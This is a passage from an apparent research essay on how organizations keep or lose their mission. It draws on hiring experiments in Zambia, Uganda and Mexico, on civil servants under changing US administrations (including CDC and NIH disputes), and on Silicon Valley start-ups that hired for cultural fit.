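The firm could try a stricter test, but to make 80% of its hires committed again while still passing 80% of committed applicants, the test would have to pass only about 1 in 28 uncommitted applicants, down from 3 in 10. The firm could also interview everyone three times and hire only from those who pass every interview. If the interviews were independent, 77% of hires would be committed, but the firm would turn away almost half of the committed applicants.

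Coaching undoes most of that gain. If an employer is known for asking about its mission, applicants with a good reason to want the job will learn what to answer. Suppose half of the uncommitted applicants pass at the same rate as the committed ones. With one interview, the committed share of hires falls from 32% to 20%, and a firm that doubles in size ends up with only half its workforce committed. Three interviews raise the committed share of hires only to 25%, because a rehearsed answer works as well the third time as the first. If every uncommitted applicant learns the answers, the committed share of hires is 15%, the same as among applicants.

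Evidence of commitment is harder to fake when producing it requires a sacrifice, such as years of volunteering or accepting a lower salary than a rival offers. The Peace Corps process may work partly because few people would spend nine months applying for a hard, badly paid job they did not want. A rich company has a harder time getting such evidence, because its staff give up very little by working there.

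Fame attracts more committed applicants even as it lowers their share of the pool. If a firm's applicants increase from 1,000 to 10,000 while the committed share falls from 60% to 15%, the number of committed applicants rises from 600 to 1,500. The firm can still fill its jobs with believers if it can recognize them and can limit its growth to the rate at which it finds them. Mission hiring is therefore most likely to fail during rapid growth.

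Departures add to the dilution. Suppose the firm of 1,000, with its 560 committed staff, announces a change that leads a quarter of the committed staff and 5% of the others to leave. If the firm replaces them from the new applicant pool, its committed share falls from 56% to 47%. That drop is about three-quarters as large as the one from the second doubling.

### Where the predictions part

Most of these theories predict that in good times committed people will apply, probably accept less money, and stay. Evidence that they do so therefore can't distinguish between those theories. The useful cases are those where leaders tried to change the organization's purpose while a committed workforce was in place.

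In such a case, Besley and Ghatak's model implies that leaders will hesitate more the more their staff would lose and the harder the staff are to replace. Organizations with scarce, specialized believers should drift later than those whose believers are easy to replace, and all of them should drift if the gain is large enough. On Michels's account, the staff's commitment should make almost no difference as long as the leaders agree among themselves. If committed staff without a vote stop a united leadership, that is evidence against his account.

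Zald and Ash's proposition implies that among old organizations, those that are hardest to join should have changed purpose least and split most. Schneider's cycle also implies that they should change slowly, but that the mix of staff should shift before the purpose does, usually after a surge of hiring or a change at the top. The panel study of start-ups that hired for cultural fit can test part of this, since it followed firms as they grew and replaced their founders. If the purpose instead changes first and the staff turn over afterward, the leaders changed course and the staff followed or left, which is closer to Michels's account.

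Hirschman's and Michels's theories differ on what happens after committed people leave. If drift speeds up, their objections had been slowing it, but if the pace doesn't change, they probably had little influence.

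## Recruitment experiments: what selecting for motivation changes

Besley and Ghatak's model predicts that people who care about a purpose will work harder for the same pay, and that modest pay will help separate them from everyone else. This is hard to test with ordinary personnel data, because employers with an inspiring purpose also differ from other employers in many ways. Economists have avoided this problem by advertising one job in several ways, choosing at random who sees which advertisement, and treating everyone hired alike. Any later difference between the groups should come from who applied and who got the job.

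### Two posters in Zambia

In 2010 Zambia's government created a civil-service job, community health assistant, that involved visiting households in remote areas. Until then, religious and charitable organizations had supplied informal health workers, often volunteers. The health ministry's director of human resources worried about what would happen once the new assistants saw themselves as civil servants, and asked, "Will they be connected to the community?"

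In *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020) used the recruitment drive to find out. They randomly assigned 48 districts to two recruitment posters, half to each. One asked "Want to serve your community?" and named local health-post staff as future colleagues. The other invited people to "gain skills and boost your career," listed nursing and other senior jobs as later possibilities, and promised contact with medical experts. Neither poster mentioned pay. The experiment therefore compared a career appeal with one close to what a founder makes when recruiting for mission.

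All the recruits then trained for a year and heard the same information about careers. When the recruits arrived, the researchers gave each of them 50 beans to divide among cards naming benefits of the job. The career-poster recruits put 16% of their beans on a good future career, and the others put 12%. Both groups put the most beans on serving the community. When the researchers repeated the exercise almost two years later, the two groups' answers were nearly identical.

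The drive drew 2,457 applications, and the researchers questioned the 1,585 people who came to interviews. Applicants who had seen the career poster had exam results about a fifth of a standard deviation better, and 25% of them hoped for a more senior medical job, compared with 19% of the others. They also seemed less prosocial (less concerned with helping others), but the evidence for this is weak. The researchers asked applicants whether they expected to be in the community in five to ten years, and had them choose among drawings of two circles, labeled "self" and "community," that overlapped by different amounts. The career group averaged 2.34 on the resulting scale and the community group 2.51, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

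Local panels of five then chose whom to hire. They gave most weight to exam results and some to career ambition and prosociality. Hires in the career districts had better exam results than hires in the community districts, but both groups had the same average prosociality, 2.55.

The 307 recruits who finished training started work in August 2012. Over the next 18 months, those who had answered the community poster made an average of 319 household visits each, and those who had answered the career poster made 94 more, or 29%. The workers reported their own visits by text message, but Ashraf and colleagues found that the reports agreed well with clinic records and with what households remembered. The career recruits also held nearly twice as many community meetings. The two groups worked similar hours, so the career recruits apparently got more done per hour. Their lead stayed at about 30 visits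 in every half-year, while the community recruits' average fell from 167 visits in the first half-year to 60 in the last.

The people they served seem to have benefited. Births in health centers increased by 30% in the career districts relative to the others, and polio vaccinations by 20%. In a survey of 738 households, 21% of young children in the community-poster districts were underweight, and the share in the career districts was about 5 percentage points lower. This gap is the 25% reduction in child malnutrition for which the study is known. It is a difference between two sets of districts, not a fall over time. Under the researchers' two stricter tests, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 6% or 11% of the time. An index that combines the children's weight and arm measurements shows a clearer difference.

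### Why the career poster did not cost motivation

According to Ashraf and colleagues, the hires were equally prosocial because of what talented people could earn elsewhere. A hypothetical example, which ignores the applicant's chance of being hired, shows the reasoning. Suppose the wage is worth 5 to everyone, helping the community is worth 0 to 10 depending on the person, and career prospects add 2 for anyone who reads about them. People apply if the total is more than they could get elsewhere.

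| Could get elsewhere | Answers the community poster if helping is worth more than | Answers the career poster if helping is worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 1 |
| 12 | 7 | 5 |
| 16 | nobody applies | 9 |

In the first two rows, the career poster attracts people who care less, which is what policymakers fear. In the third row, it attracts able people who would not have responded to the community poster and who apply only if they care a great deal. A panel that hires the most able applicants takes them from the third row and never reaches the less prosocial people in the first. When the researchers simulated panels that picked applicants at random, the career hires were slightly less prosocial than the community hires, at 2.46 against 2.54.

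The reasoning holds only if applicants know that the job helps people, panels can recognize ability, and able people can earn more elsewhere. A rich company that pays its ablest staff more than they could earn elsewhere does not meet the last condition. Able people would apply whether or not they cared about its purpose, so hiring the ablest would no longer also bring in the most committed.

Ability and prosociality also don't fully explain the career recruits' lead in visits. The five traits that best predicted performance account for only 44% of it. The career poster evidently attracted people with useful qualities that the exams and questionnaires missed, so an employer could not have recruited the same people by keeping the community poster and setting a stricter test.

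### The promised careers

According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Motivating Community Health Workers with Career Incentives*, Zambia's health ministry went on to use the career posters nationwide, and the World Health Organization cited the experiment in a 2018 guideline that recommended offering community health workers a career ladder. James Wintrup, who did interviews and ethnographic research in Zambia in 2019 and 2020, argues in *Promising careers?* that the result was harmful because the government recruited thousands of workers with the posters but never built the career ladder into the position, which gave them "false hope." He holds the government responsible, but also blames the economists for treating the workers as civil servants and overlooking how reluctant governments have been to offer such workers careers.

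Ashraf and her co-authors replied in *Commentary on "Promising careers?"* that community health assistants and community health workers have separate roles in Zambia. The distinction matters because a government reluctant to promote informal workers may still be willing to promote civil servants. In *Ethics, policy, and politics* (2022), Wintrup maintained that the trial had caused harm and added that the economists had not addressed the politics of running such trials in poorer countries.

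The original article reports that by 2019, seven years after the first 307 assistants started work, five had applied for higher professional training and the training schools had accepted three of them. A route upward existed, but hardly anyone had taken it, which fits Wintrup's account better than the poster's. The experiment could not have detected any disappointment over this, because assistants had to wait two years before applying for a higher post and the researchers counted visits for only 18 months. The finding that career recruits work harder therefore covers only a period when they could still expect to advance.

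### Higher advertised pay in Uganda

An experiment in Uganda produced almost the opposite result. BRAC, a large nongovernmental organization, was recruiting women as part-time health promoters in villages where it had not worked before. They would visit homes, give health advice and check on pregnant women and new mothers. BRAC paid them no salary but let them keep a margin on soap, salt, oil and other goods they sold on their rounds, so the job was partly public service and partly small business.

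Deserranno (2019), in *Financial Incentives as Signals*, varied how much the job seemed to pay. BRAC's promoters already working elsewhere earned from almost nothing to about 200,000 shillings ($59) a month. According to *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*, a summary by the research center J-PAL, some women saw a leaflet saying they could earn up to 200,000 shillings a month. Others read that they could earn up to 30,000, or at least 7,000. The actual terms were the same for everyone. About 4,900 women in 315 village microfinance groups saw one of the leaflets and could then apply in private, and a BRAC officer chose one woman from each group.

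The high-pay leaflet attracted about three applicants per vacancy, compared with two for the low-pay leaflet. But women who had volunteered in the health sector were 36% less likely to apply under the high-pay leaflet than under the low-pay one, as Deserranno reports in the thesis version of the study, *Essays in Development Economics* (2015). Women who had never volunteered were three times as likely to apply.

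Pay had this effect because the women knew little about the job and used the pay to guess what kind of job it was. In a separate experiment with about 6,800 women, 40% of those who saw the low-pay leaflet thought promoters did the job mainly to earn money rather than to improve health. The high-pay leaflet raised that share by 7 percentage points but did not change views of how hard the work was or how many hours it took.

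BRAC's officers preferred candidates who valued the job's effect on the community, but could choose only among the women who had applied. The researchers later gave the 301 women who were hired a chance to donate privately to a public-health charity. Those recruited with the high-pay leaflet gave 55% less than those recruited with the low-pay leaflet.

Over two years, 27% of the promoters quit. The rate was 14 percentage points higher in the high-pay group than in the low-pay group, or 72% higher according to J-PAL. Deserranno attributes most of the gap to the kind of women who joined, but controlling for their measured prosociality shrinks it by only 40%. Disappointment could account for a good part of the rest, because women in the high-pay group earned much less than the leaflet had led them to expect. Within each group, though, women who had volunteered before were 13 percentage points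 less likely to quit, and the more prosocial women made more visits and earned more from sales. BRAC has since changed its recruitment to stress the voluntary side of the job and play down the earnings.

### Does high pay drive out motivated applicants?

The Ugandan result suggests that higher pay can put off motivated applicants, but Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, found no sign of this when Mexico's government recruited for public-sector jobs. They randomly assigned the salaries announced at different recruitment sites, then randomized the job offers. J-PAL's page on the study, *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*, reports a sample of 1,920 people in 106 localities. Higher salaries attracted applicants who had higher IQ scores and more desirable personality traits, and who were at least as inclined toward public-sector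 work. People were also more likely to accept the job when it paid more. The researchers estimated that a 10% higher wage increased the supply of willing workers by about 20%.

One likely reason for the difference is how much applicants already knew about the job. Deserranno argues that higher pay for a familiar job attracts people who want money without putting off those who want to serve, because applicants learn nothing new about the work from it. Most people have some idea of what a government job involves, but the Ugandan women had never met a BRAC health promoter. In Zambia, the career recruits did not expect better pay than the others, and both groups ranked service to the community first.

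The number of applicants matters too. The Zambian panels interviewed nearly five candidates for every post, so they could pass over the less committed ones. In a Ugandan village with two or three applicants, discouraging one volunteer could change who got the job. The Ugandan applicants also differed little in education, so there were few exceptionally able people for high pay to attract.

The studies also measured motivation in different ways. In Mexico, applicants answered questions about motivation in an exam that helped decide whether they got the job, and those who wanted it for a high salary had the most reason to seem devoted. The Zambian applicants answered theirs on the day of their interviews. The Ugandan promoters gave away their own money in private, after they had been hired. A private donation is much harder to fake than an exam answer, and the Ugandan experiment was the only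 one in which the money-minded message clearly brought in less motivated staff. The Zambian result is still credible because the household visits there are evidence of conduct, but the Mexican finding that pay does not harm motivation relies on what applicants chose to report.

A well-known organization that raises its pay should therefore expect more uncommitted applicants rather than fewer committed ones. An unfamiliar organization may also lose some committed applicants. Its founder can reduce that risk by explaining what the work is for, so applicants don't have to guess from the salary. None of these experiments offered as much money as a rich company can, so they give little guidance about pay at several times the going rate.

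Recruitment messages may also matter less than the Zambian result suggests. *Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality*, a set of research slides on public services, reports that community monitoring and financial incentives made a difference, while changes in recruitment produced "little movement." But in *When financial incentives backfire*, Wagner, Asiimwe and Levine (2020) randomly assigned Ugandan health workers either to sell a treatment for child diarrhea door to door and keep the profit, or to deliver it free. The sellers visited fewer households, apparently because neighbors disapproved of selling and admired giving. These workers already had the job, so the result doesn't reflect who applied, but it supports Deserranno's view that adding a commercial side changes what people think health work is.

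### Matching people to missions

Advertisements change many things about a group of recruits at once. To isolate the effect of caring about an employer's purpose, researchers can randomly assign people to employers whose purposes they do or do not share. Marvel, Resh and Wen (2018) did this online in *The Persistence of Prosocial Work Effort as a Function of Mission Match*. Participants worked on behalf of an organization whose mission they identified with either strongly or weakly, and the researchers looked at who kept going when faced with unreasonable performance demands.

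Identifying with the organization's specific mission predicted persistence better than a general willingness to sacrifice for others, and that willingness did not strengthen the effect of identifying with the mission. This suggests asking applicants what they think of the employer's purpose rather than whether they are generous. A nurse who would work through the night for patients, for example, may not feel strongly about preventing industrial accidents.

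The matched participants put up with more from the organization, including unreasonable demands. That persistence has both benefits and risks for a founder who fears drift, because the founder may need staff to refuse a demand when it is unreasonable. The online experiment had no task in which stopping served the mission.

Baethge and Fiedler, in *Aligning Mission Preferences*, tested whether people who choose their own employer work harder. They ran 55-minute laboratory sessions with 264 students at a German university, who imagined working for the central bank, the foreign office, a market-research company or a consulting firm. About half chose their organization, and the researchers assigned the others to one. The students then played a coordination game in which a group does only as well as its least hard-working member.

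Students who chose their organization shared its values more. But choosing did not directly raise a group's performance or make a bonus work better. The match between the student's values and the organization's mattered, whether or not the student had chosen the organization. This supports the idea that self-selection is useful mainly because it produces a match. The experiment is weak evidence about real workplaces, since the students played employees for only an hour and earned about €9.50 each.

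### Drift within a single job

These experiments measured who applied, who accepted, how much work people did and whether they stayed, but not whether an organization's purpose changed. They ran for 55 minutes in the German laboratory and up to two years in Uganda. The researchers had to keep the job the same for everyone so that they could trace differences in performance to the people hired. A single village health promoter also could not have redirected BRAC.

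The field experiments contain some evidence about the everyday choices through which drift can build up. Ugandan promoters chose whom to visit, and households with pregnant women or small children took more time. Women recruited with the low-pay leaflet visited these households more often than those recruited with the high-pay leaflet. Favoring quicker visits is a small-scale version of the microfinance lender's staff moving toward easier clients, and here the recruitment message affected how much it happened.

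The Zambian career recruits showed no such tendency. They saw as many women and children per household as the others, spent as long on each visit, and made more return visits. They had come partly for the career, but had also passed a panel that valued service, and the job gave them nothing to sell. An employer may therefore be able to hire ambitious people without this kind of drift if the work offers no easier and more profitable way to spend the day.

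To test whether committed staff can resist a change of purpose imposed from above, a researcher would have to randomly assign such staff to some branches of an organization, have its leaders change course in every branch, and compare the results. Few leaders would agree to this, but elections create a similar situation in government agencies by putting new leaders with different aims in charge of staff who joined under the old ones.

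## Government agencies: committed staff under leaders who change course

Every four or eight years, a new American president takes over agencies staffed by people hired under earlier administrations, and often wants them to do something different. Researchers followed the Zambian health workers under one set of leaders, but federal employees have to decide how to respond when their leaders change course. Because elections follow a fixed schedule that agencies don't control, researchers can compare the same employees before and after a new president takes office, although elections don't assign presidents at random.

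### The same officer under two presidents

Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023), in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, linked federal personnel records for 1997 to 2019 with voter registration data. They matched almost two million employees, about two-thirds of those in the records, and classified each as a Democrat, a Republican or an independent. They call an employee "aligned" when the president belongs to the employee's party.

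Political appointees, whom a president or department head can dismiss at any time, changed with the president. About 80% were Democrats under Clinton and Obama, and about 30% under Bush and Trump. Among career civil servants, the Democratic share differed by only 0.2 percentage points depending on which party held the White House. Those whose party was out of power did not earn noticeably less or face more transfers out of Washington. Many civil servants therefore spend years working for a president from the other party.

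To test whether this affects their work, the researchers studied procurement officers, who award government contracts and then monitor them. They traced about 1.08 million contracts from 2004 to 2019 to 15,187 officers, leaving out the Defense Department. For each contract they calculated the cost overrun, which is the percentage change from the initial cost to the final cost. The average was 18.6%.

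The researchers compared each officer's overruns under one president with the same officer's overruns under another, because Democratic and Republican officers may do different jobs. Suppose that when Trump succeeded Obama, average overruns rose from 18% to 20% among Democratic officers and stayed at 18% among Republicans. The average rise across the two groups is then one point. Relative to that, the change of president added a point for Democrats, who became misaligned, and removed a point for Republicans, who became aligned.

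The actual effect was about that size. Misalignment raised cost overruns by 1.1% of a contract's initial value, or about 6% of the average overrun. The estimate in the 2021 working paper was 8% of the average overrun. The effect was larger, at 1.8% of initial value, for contracts of $25,000 or more, where an officer's attention probably matters more. For smaller contracts, it was small enough that it could be due to chance. Long contracts also had longer delays under misaligned officers. The effect was about the same size when Obama succeeded Bush as when Trump succeeded Obama, so it is not specific to Democrats or to Trump.

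Spenkuch and colleagues think the cause is morale. They found no sign that misaligned officers had more work, harder contracts or worse prospects of promotion. They also analyzed 5.6 million responses to a government survey of federal employees. The survey is anonymous and does not ask about party, so they estimated how likely each respondent was to be a Democrat from sex, minority status and department. Under Democratic presidents, people more likely to be Democrats reported more effort and identified more with their agency's mission. They also reported somewhat more trust in their supervisors and somewhat more useful feedback, so belief in the mission may not be the whole explanation.

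Besley and Ghatak's model predicts this loss of effort when leaders change an organization's purpose, but the loss is too small to deter a president from changing policy. On a $1 million contract, the average overrun is $186,000, and misalignment adds about $11,000. Procurement officers may be a mild case, since they buy much the same things under every president. A scientist whose own program is under attack probably loses more motivation. Party is also only a rough proxy for mission commitment.

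Staff also don't protect an agency's mission by working less hard when they disagree with its leaders. If an officer at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) monitors a hazardous-waste cleanup less closely after an election result they dislike, the cleanup costs more and pollution lasts longer.

### Who leaves after an election

*Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government* (Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis, 2016) studies departures using the records of 3.5 million civilian employees from 1988 to 2011. It focuses mostly on the career Senior Executive Service, about 7,000 managers who work directly below the political appointees. In an ordinary year 7.7% of them leave the government, compared with 9.3% in a new president's first year, a difference of about 110 people.

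The researchers also used experts' ratings to classify agencies as liberal, moderate or conservative, and counted an agency as mismatched if it was liberal under a Republican president or conservative under a Democrat. About 20% of senior executives leave over three years if the president stays the same and their agency matches the president and ranks high on the president's agenda. About 26% leave if the president is new and their agency is mismatched and low-priority, so roughly three-quarters stay even in the least favorable conditions.

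Among lower-ranking staff, elections had little effect on departures, and those in the upper-middle grades were slightly less likely to leave in a new president's first year. Bolton and colleagues suspect they were waiting to fill jobs that senior executives had vacated. The effect of mismatch faded after about three years and reversed in second terms, perhaps because people who could work with the administration had replaced those who left.

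This fits Hirschman's worry that the people best able to resist a change leave first. But the records do not include anyone's reasons for leaving or staying. Bolton and colleagues cite Golden's study of the Reagan years, which found that many officials stayed and either argued against the new policies or carried them out.

### Who controls the hiring

Federal managers have limited power to choose and dismiss staff, so evidence from workplaces where managers have more is useful. Cheng (2016) studied a nationally representative sample of nearly 6,500 American public schools in *Do Personnel Policies Matter for Organizational Mission Coherence?* Where administrators had more influence over hiring, or faced fewer formal barriers to dismissing teachers, teachers reported more agreement about the school's mission.

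Cheng presents this as a description, not as proof of cause. The cause could run the other way, since a school whose staff already work well together may win more freedom from its district. Even if control over hiring does produce agreement, the agreement is with whoever has that control. Civil-service protection, by contrast, leaves leaders with staff who disagree with them and stops those leaders from removing the people who remember what the agency was for. Founders usually keep the power to hire and pass it to their successors, so mission hiring in a private organization resembles hiring in Cheng's schools more than hiring in the civil service.

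### The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention

Scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US agency for preventing disease, had clashed with political leaders before 2020. That year they disagreed with the first Trump administration over what to tell the public about COVID-19. Spenkuch and colleagues recount that Michael Caputo, a spokesman for the health department, accused the agency of harboring a "resistance unit."

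The dispute in 2025 was mainly about vaccines. In June the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, dismissed the whole panel of experts that advises the CDC on who should be vaccinated. In late July the Senate confirmed Trump's nominee for CDC director, the government scientist Susan Monarez. The White House fired her less than a month after she took office. Monarez told a Senate committee in September that Kennedy had ordered her to approve the new panel's recommendations in advance and to fire career scientists without cause. Kennedy denied demanding advance approval, and said he had asked her to resign because she told him she was not trustworthy. A White House spokesman said she was not aligned with the president's agenda.

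Several senior officials resigned almost at once, including Debra Houry, the chief medical officer, and the heads of the centers responsible for immunization and for emerging infections. Leaving together and explaining their reasons in public made their exit especially forceful.

The resignations did not get Monarez her job back, and in December 2025 the new panel voted to stop recommending a hepatitis B shot at birth for every baby. The officials best placed to argue against that vote from inside had already left. It is far from clear that they could have prevented it by staying, since Kennedy chose the panel's members and could ask the president to remove a director who would not cooperate.

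The CDC's leadership has remained unsettled. The director of the National Institutes of Health moved to the agency in early 2026, and by October Erica Schwartz was its director. That month Jennifer Shuford, the deputy director and chief medical officer, announced that she was leaving too. Trump had appointed her to help steady the agency, according to NPR's *CDC deputy director resigns as the agency faces mounting criticism* (2026). She thanked Trump and Kennedy and said she wanted more time with her family, according to ABC News' *CDC's chief medical officer resigns after being hired in April* (2026), so her departure is not evidence of another protest.

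In a *Wall Street Journal* article published days after the firing, Kennedy presented his aim as correcting mission drift, arguing that the CDC had strayed from infectious disease and lost the public's trust. The complaint has some basis, because the agency began in 1946 as a center for controlling communicable diseases and has since taken on much else. But it does little to support his position in the vaccine dispute, because vaccination is central to controlling communicable disease.

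### The dissenters at the National Institutes of Health

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds and carries out medical research. In June 2025 about 300 of its employees sent its director, Jay Bhattacharya, an open letter called the Bethesda Declaration, and nearly 500 eventually signed. "We dissent to Administration policies that undermine the NIH mission," they wrote, according to KFF Health News' *'We Dissent'*. They objected to the cancellation of hundreds of grants, the firing of more than 1,000 employees and a plan to end billions of dollars in funding for partners abroad.

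The signers modeled their letter on the Great Barrington Declaration, an open letter against pandemic lockdowns that Bhattacharya had co-written in 2020, as Fierce Biotech's *300-plus NIH staffers demand director reverse funding and workforce cuts* explains. The choice was shrewd because he had become well known by dissenting from public-health officials.

The administration also claimed to be serving the agency's mission. A 2025 executive order directed agencies to follow the principles of "gold standard science," which include reproducibility, transparency and openness about error and uncertainty. NIH's *Leading in Gold Standard Science* (2025) described those principles as central to the NIH mission and promised more support for replication and more training in it. In reply to the complaint about foreign partners, officials said closer scrutiny of the money was "a basic fiduciary responsibility."

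Few scientists would object to those principles. The plan describes the kind of research the leadership wanted, but it doesn't show whether ending a particular grant served that aim. Deciding which side was faithful to the mission would require checking whether the terminated grants were weaker, by the plan's standards, than the ones that continued.

Bhattacharya held a roundtable with dissenters in July 2025. They say he largely ignored their concerns, according to *Bethesda Declaration One Year Later*, published by 27 UNIHTED, an advocacy group that a dismissed NIH employee helped to found. R&D World's *NIH employees warn of institutionalized destruction one year after Bethesda Declaration* (2026) quotes them describing the 2026 changes as "coordinated, systematic, institutionalized destruction." The reply on his behalf was that he was committed to transparency and constructive debate.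 In *Changing policies without staff input is creating foreseeable damage* (August 2026), 27 UNIHTED was still complaining that leaders proposed changes to long-standing policies with very little staff input.

Newhouse (2026) reports in *A year after sounding the alarm* that by June 2026 the NIH had lost more than 4,400 people, about a fifth of its staff. Seventy-four current and former employees backed the anniversary report, 39 of them by name. Far more had signed the letter, though helping to produce a 37-page report is a bigger commitment than signing a letter.

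Some people left because of the mission. Jennifer Troyer, a division director at the genome institute, quit after more than two decades and told KFF Health News that her only reason was the way the NIH now agreed to fund research. A colleague who left in September was considering a job selling real estate, which he said was less stressful and paid better. Others had little choice because the government was cutting jobs. The total number of departures therefore doesn't measure how many people left out of commitment to the mission.

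Jenna Norton, the best-known dissenter, did get her job back. Norton, a program director who had helped organize the letter, criticized the administration before and during the government shutdown of autumn 2025, and the NIH put her on leave when it ended, according to Michigan Public's *She criticized President Trump during the shutdown* (2025). UC Irvine's *Fed Update* (2026) reports that she returned in May 2026, after the government had reinstated 14 employees of the federal disaster agency who had signed a critical letter of their own. Her whistleblower complaint was still pending in November, according to her lawyers in Katz Banks Kumin's *One Year Later, Reinstated NIH Whistleblower Dr. Jenna Norton Is Still Waiting* (2026).

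The administration's clearest defeat came when Congress rejected its proposed cuts to the NIH budget. Health Care Compliance Association's *Congress Rejects Cuts, but Control of NIH Is Weak* (2026) reports that the vote changed little inside the agency. The letter may have helped persuade some members of Congress, but universities, patients' groups and Nobel laureates were also objecting, and nobody has separated their influence from the letter's.

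### Fidelity or obstruction?

Supporters of the dissenters see career staff protecting a public mission from temporary leaders, while critics see unelected employees resisting an elected government. *Can Bureaucracy Love Science?*, from the American Institute for Economic Research, treats the Bethesda Declaration as a symptom of a culture crisis at the NIH. The institute has a stake in the dispute, since Bhattacharya and his co-authors signed the Great Barrington Declaration there. But the objection is serious, because staff who can block a president who is wrong about vaccines can also block one who is right about something else.

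If staff were obstructing policy, one would expect it to stall wherever they disagreed with it. Spenkuch and colleagues cite press accounts of EPA staff in Trump's first term who refused to comply with orders to roll back environmental rules, or who leaked documents. Their own data offer less support for obstruction. Misaligned procurement officers were no more or less likely to open a contract to competition, and attracted as many bidders, which looks more like discouragement than sabotage. But this is a weak test, because a procurement officer can rarely stop a policy.

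There is little evidence of obstruction at the NIH either. The signers objected openly and asked the director to change course. Elizabeth Ginexi, a program officer for 22 years, told the Health Care Compliance Association that political appointees and members of the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team, were terminating the grants. Leaders who could end grants themselves did not need the program officers' cooperation. A year later, the dissenters' main complaint was that the changes had gone through, which suggests they had not managed to obstruct them.

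It is hard to test whether committed staff keep an agency doing its original work for longer than indifferent staff would, because there is no second CDC with indifferent staff to compare. Most of the visible cases are failures, but they may understate the staff's influence because quiet successes go unrecorded. A health secretary may drop an idea after hearing how many people would resign over it, or a reviewer may insist on one more safety check that nobody outside the office hears about.

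The obstruction charge also depends on which elected officials are meant. Congress creates these agencies by law and sets their budgets. On the NIH budget, the dissenters wanted roughly what Congress voted for. On other questions, such as whom the health secretary appoints to an advisory panel, the administration was using powers it claimed under existing law, and staff who disliked the result had a right to object but not to decide.

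It is fairer to judge staff by how they resist than by whether they do. Objecting in writing, or resigning and explaining why, leaves the decision with the people who answer to voters, whereas secretly delaying a lawful order takes it away from them. By that standard, the Bethesda signers and the CDC officials who resigned were not obstructing anyone. But both methods work only if somebody with power responds, which is a reason to expect little from them.

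The founder of a private organization need not worry about frustrating an election, but does have to decide how hard it should be to remove an employee who objects. Federal employees now have weaker protection against removal than they did when Spenkuch and colleagues' records end in 2019. In June 2026 Trump made about 8,000 federal employees in policy-related jobs easier to fire. Partnership for Public Service's *Quick exits* reports that in July he had 2,928 political appointees in jobs that need no Senate vote, the most in at least 40 years, while the career Senior Executive Service had shrunk to its smallest size in at least 25 years. The civil service in the older records may have been stable as much because of rules against firing people as because employees were committed to the work.

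## Start-ups that hired for cultural fit

Private founders can hire and dismiss people much more freely than federal managers, so start-ups are a good place to study the effects of choosing staff by their values. The fullest evidence comes from the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies, a study of young technology firms in Silicon Valley.

Starting in 1994, Hannan, Baron and colleagues recruited firms in computing, telecommunications, semiconductors and medical technology. Each had at least ten employees, and nearly all were no more than ten years old. Their 2006 paper, *Organizational identities and the hazard of change*, draws on interviews with founders and chief executives at 156 of these firms and tracks what happened to the firms until June 2001.

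### Five ways to run a firm

The researchers asked each founder whether they had "an organizational model or blueprint in mind" at the start. They sorted the answers by what would keep people at the firm, what it would look for in recruits and how it would control their work. The answers could combine in 36 ways, but 86 of the 156 founders described one of five combinations.

| Model | What keeps staff | Hired for | Controlled by | Founders who described it | Firms still using it at the interview |
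|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Belonging | Cultural fit | Peers and culture | 11 | 7 |
| Star | Challenging work | Long-term potential | Professional norms | 13 | 6 |
| Engineering | Challenging work | Skills | Peers and culture | 49 | 25 |
| Bureaucracy | Challenging work | Skills | Formal procedures | 8 | 5 |
| Autocracy | Money | Skills | The boss, directly | 5 | 3 |

*Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001), an earlier paper from the project, describes the commitment model as drawing on the image of a family and on the legend of Hewlett-Packard, the Valley's most admired old company. About 3% of founders wanted the family feeling and cultural fit but planned to supervise everyone themselves, a combination the researchers call an "autocratic cult variant."

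These labels record what founders remembered intending, and the typical firm was already six years old, so founders might have changed their accounts to fit how things turned out. The researchers doubt this, because the founders' recollections predicted how many managers a firm later employed, while the current chief executives' descriptions did not.

Founders also don't always do what they intend. *Walking the Talk* (Burton and O'Reilly, 2004) compared founders' stated values with what 101 of the firms did, such as whether fit was the most important criterion for each kind of job and whether future colleagues helped choose recruits. Founders who described the commitment model were no more likely than others to use such practices, though there were only eight of them. Both the values and the practices were associated with fewer failures and more stock-market listings, and each strengthened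 the other's effect. Firms tended to adopt the practices together, along with stock options, training and company-wide meetings, so it is hard to say how much hiring for fit contributed by itself.

### Fitting in and believing in a purpose

The commitment model is the closest in this research to mission hiring, because founders who used it put a recruit's values ahead of skills and expected colleagues to uphold those values. But they selected for how a recruit would connect with the others, and they hoped for attachment to the company itself, which is different from belief in a public purpose. Someone might fit in well at a firm that makes network equipment without caring whether the world's networks improve.

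In *Six Ways to be an ‘Original’*, the organizational psychologist Adam Grant (2017) equated cultural fit with mission commitment when he described the Stanford findings to students. He said that where there is cultural fit, people share the same values and "believe in the same mission," but the Stanford researchers did not measure belief in the mission.

Hannan and colleagues argue that companies regularly change their products, owners and senior leaders without losing their identity, but that a company almost certainly loses its identity if it changes the terms on which it employs people. If they are right, people hired for cultural fit might accept a new purpose fairly calmly, provided they kept the same colleagues and the same treatment. The commitment model therefore seems likely to produce commitment to the organization more than to its mission.

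### Survival, stock-market listings and growth

No firm founded on the commitment model failed. A firm counted as failed if it disbanded, vanished without a trace, or was bought in circumstances that commentators treated as a failure. By that definition, 28 of the 154 firms with usable data (18%) failed.

Eleven firms is a very small sample, however. If the founder's model made no difference, 11 of these firms picked at random would still have about a one-in-ten chance of including no failures. The paper's statistical test makes the result look far more certain, but this kind of test is unreliable when a group has no failures. The sample also has survivorship bias, because it could not include a firm that hired for fit and collapsed before the researchers arrived.

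The commitment firms also went public at about three times the rate of the engineering firms. This surprised people, since the star and engineering models seemed better suited to competing for technical talent. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Commitment Counts* calls the commitment model the "winner." Going public was a fair test of success in the Valley, where most founders and employees expected to get rich that way, but it is a poor sign that a company has kept to its purpose. For a safety-focused company that sells shares to the public, as Anthropic set out to do in 2026, a quick listing also brings outside pressure sooner.

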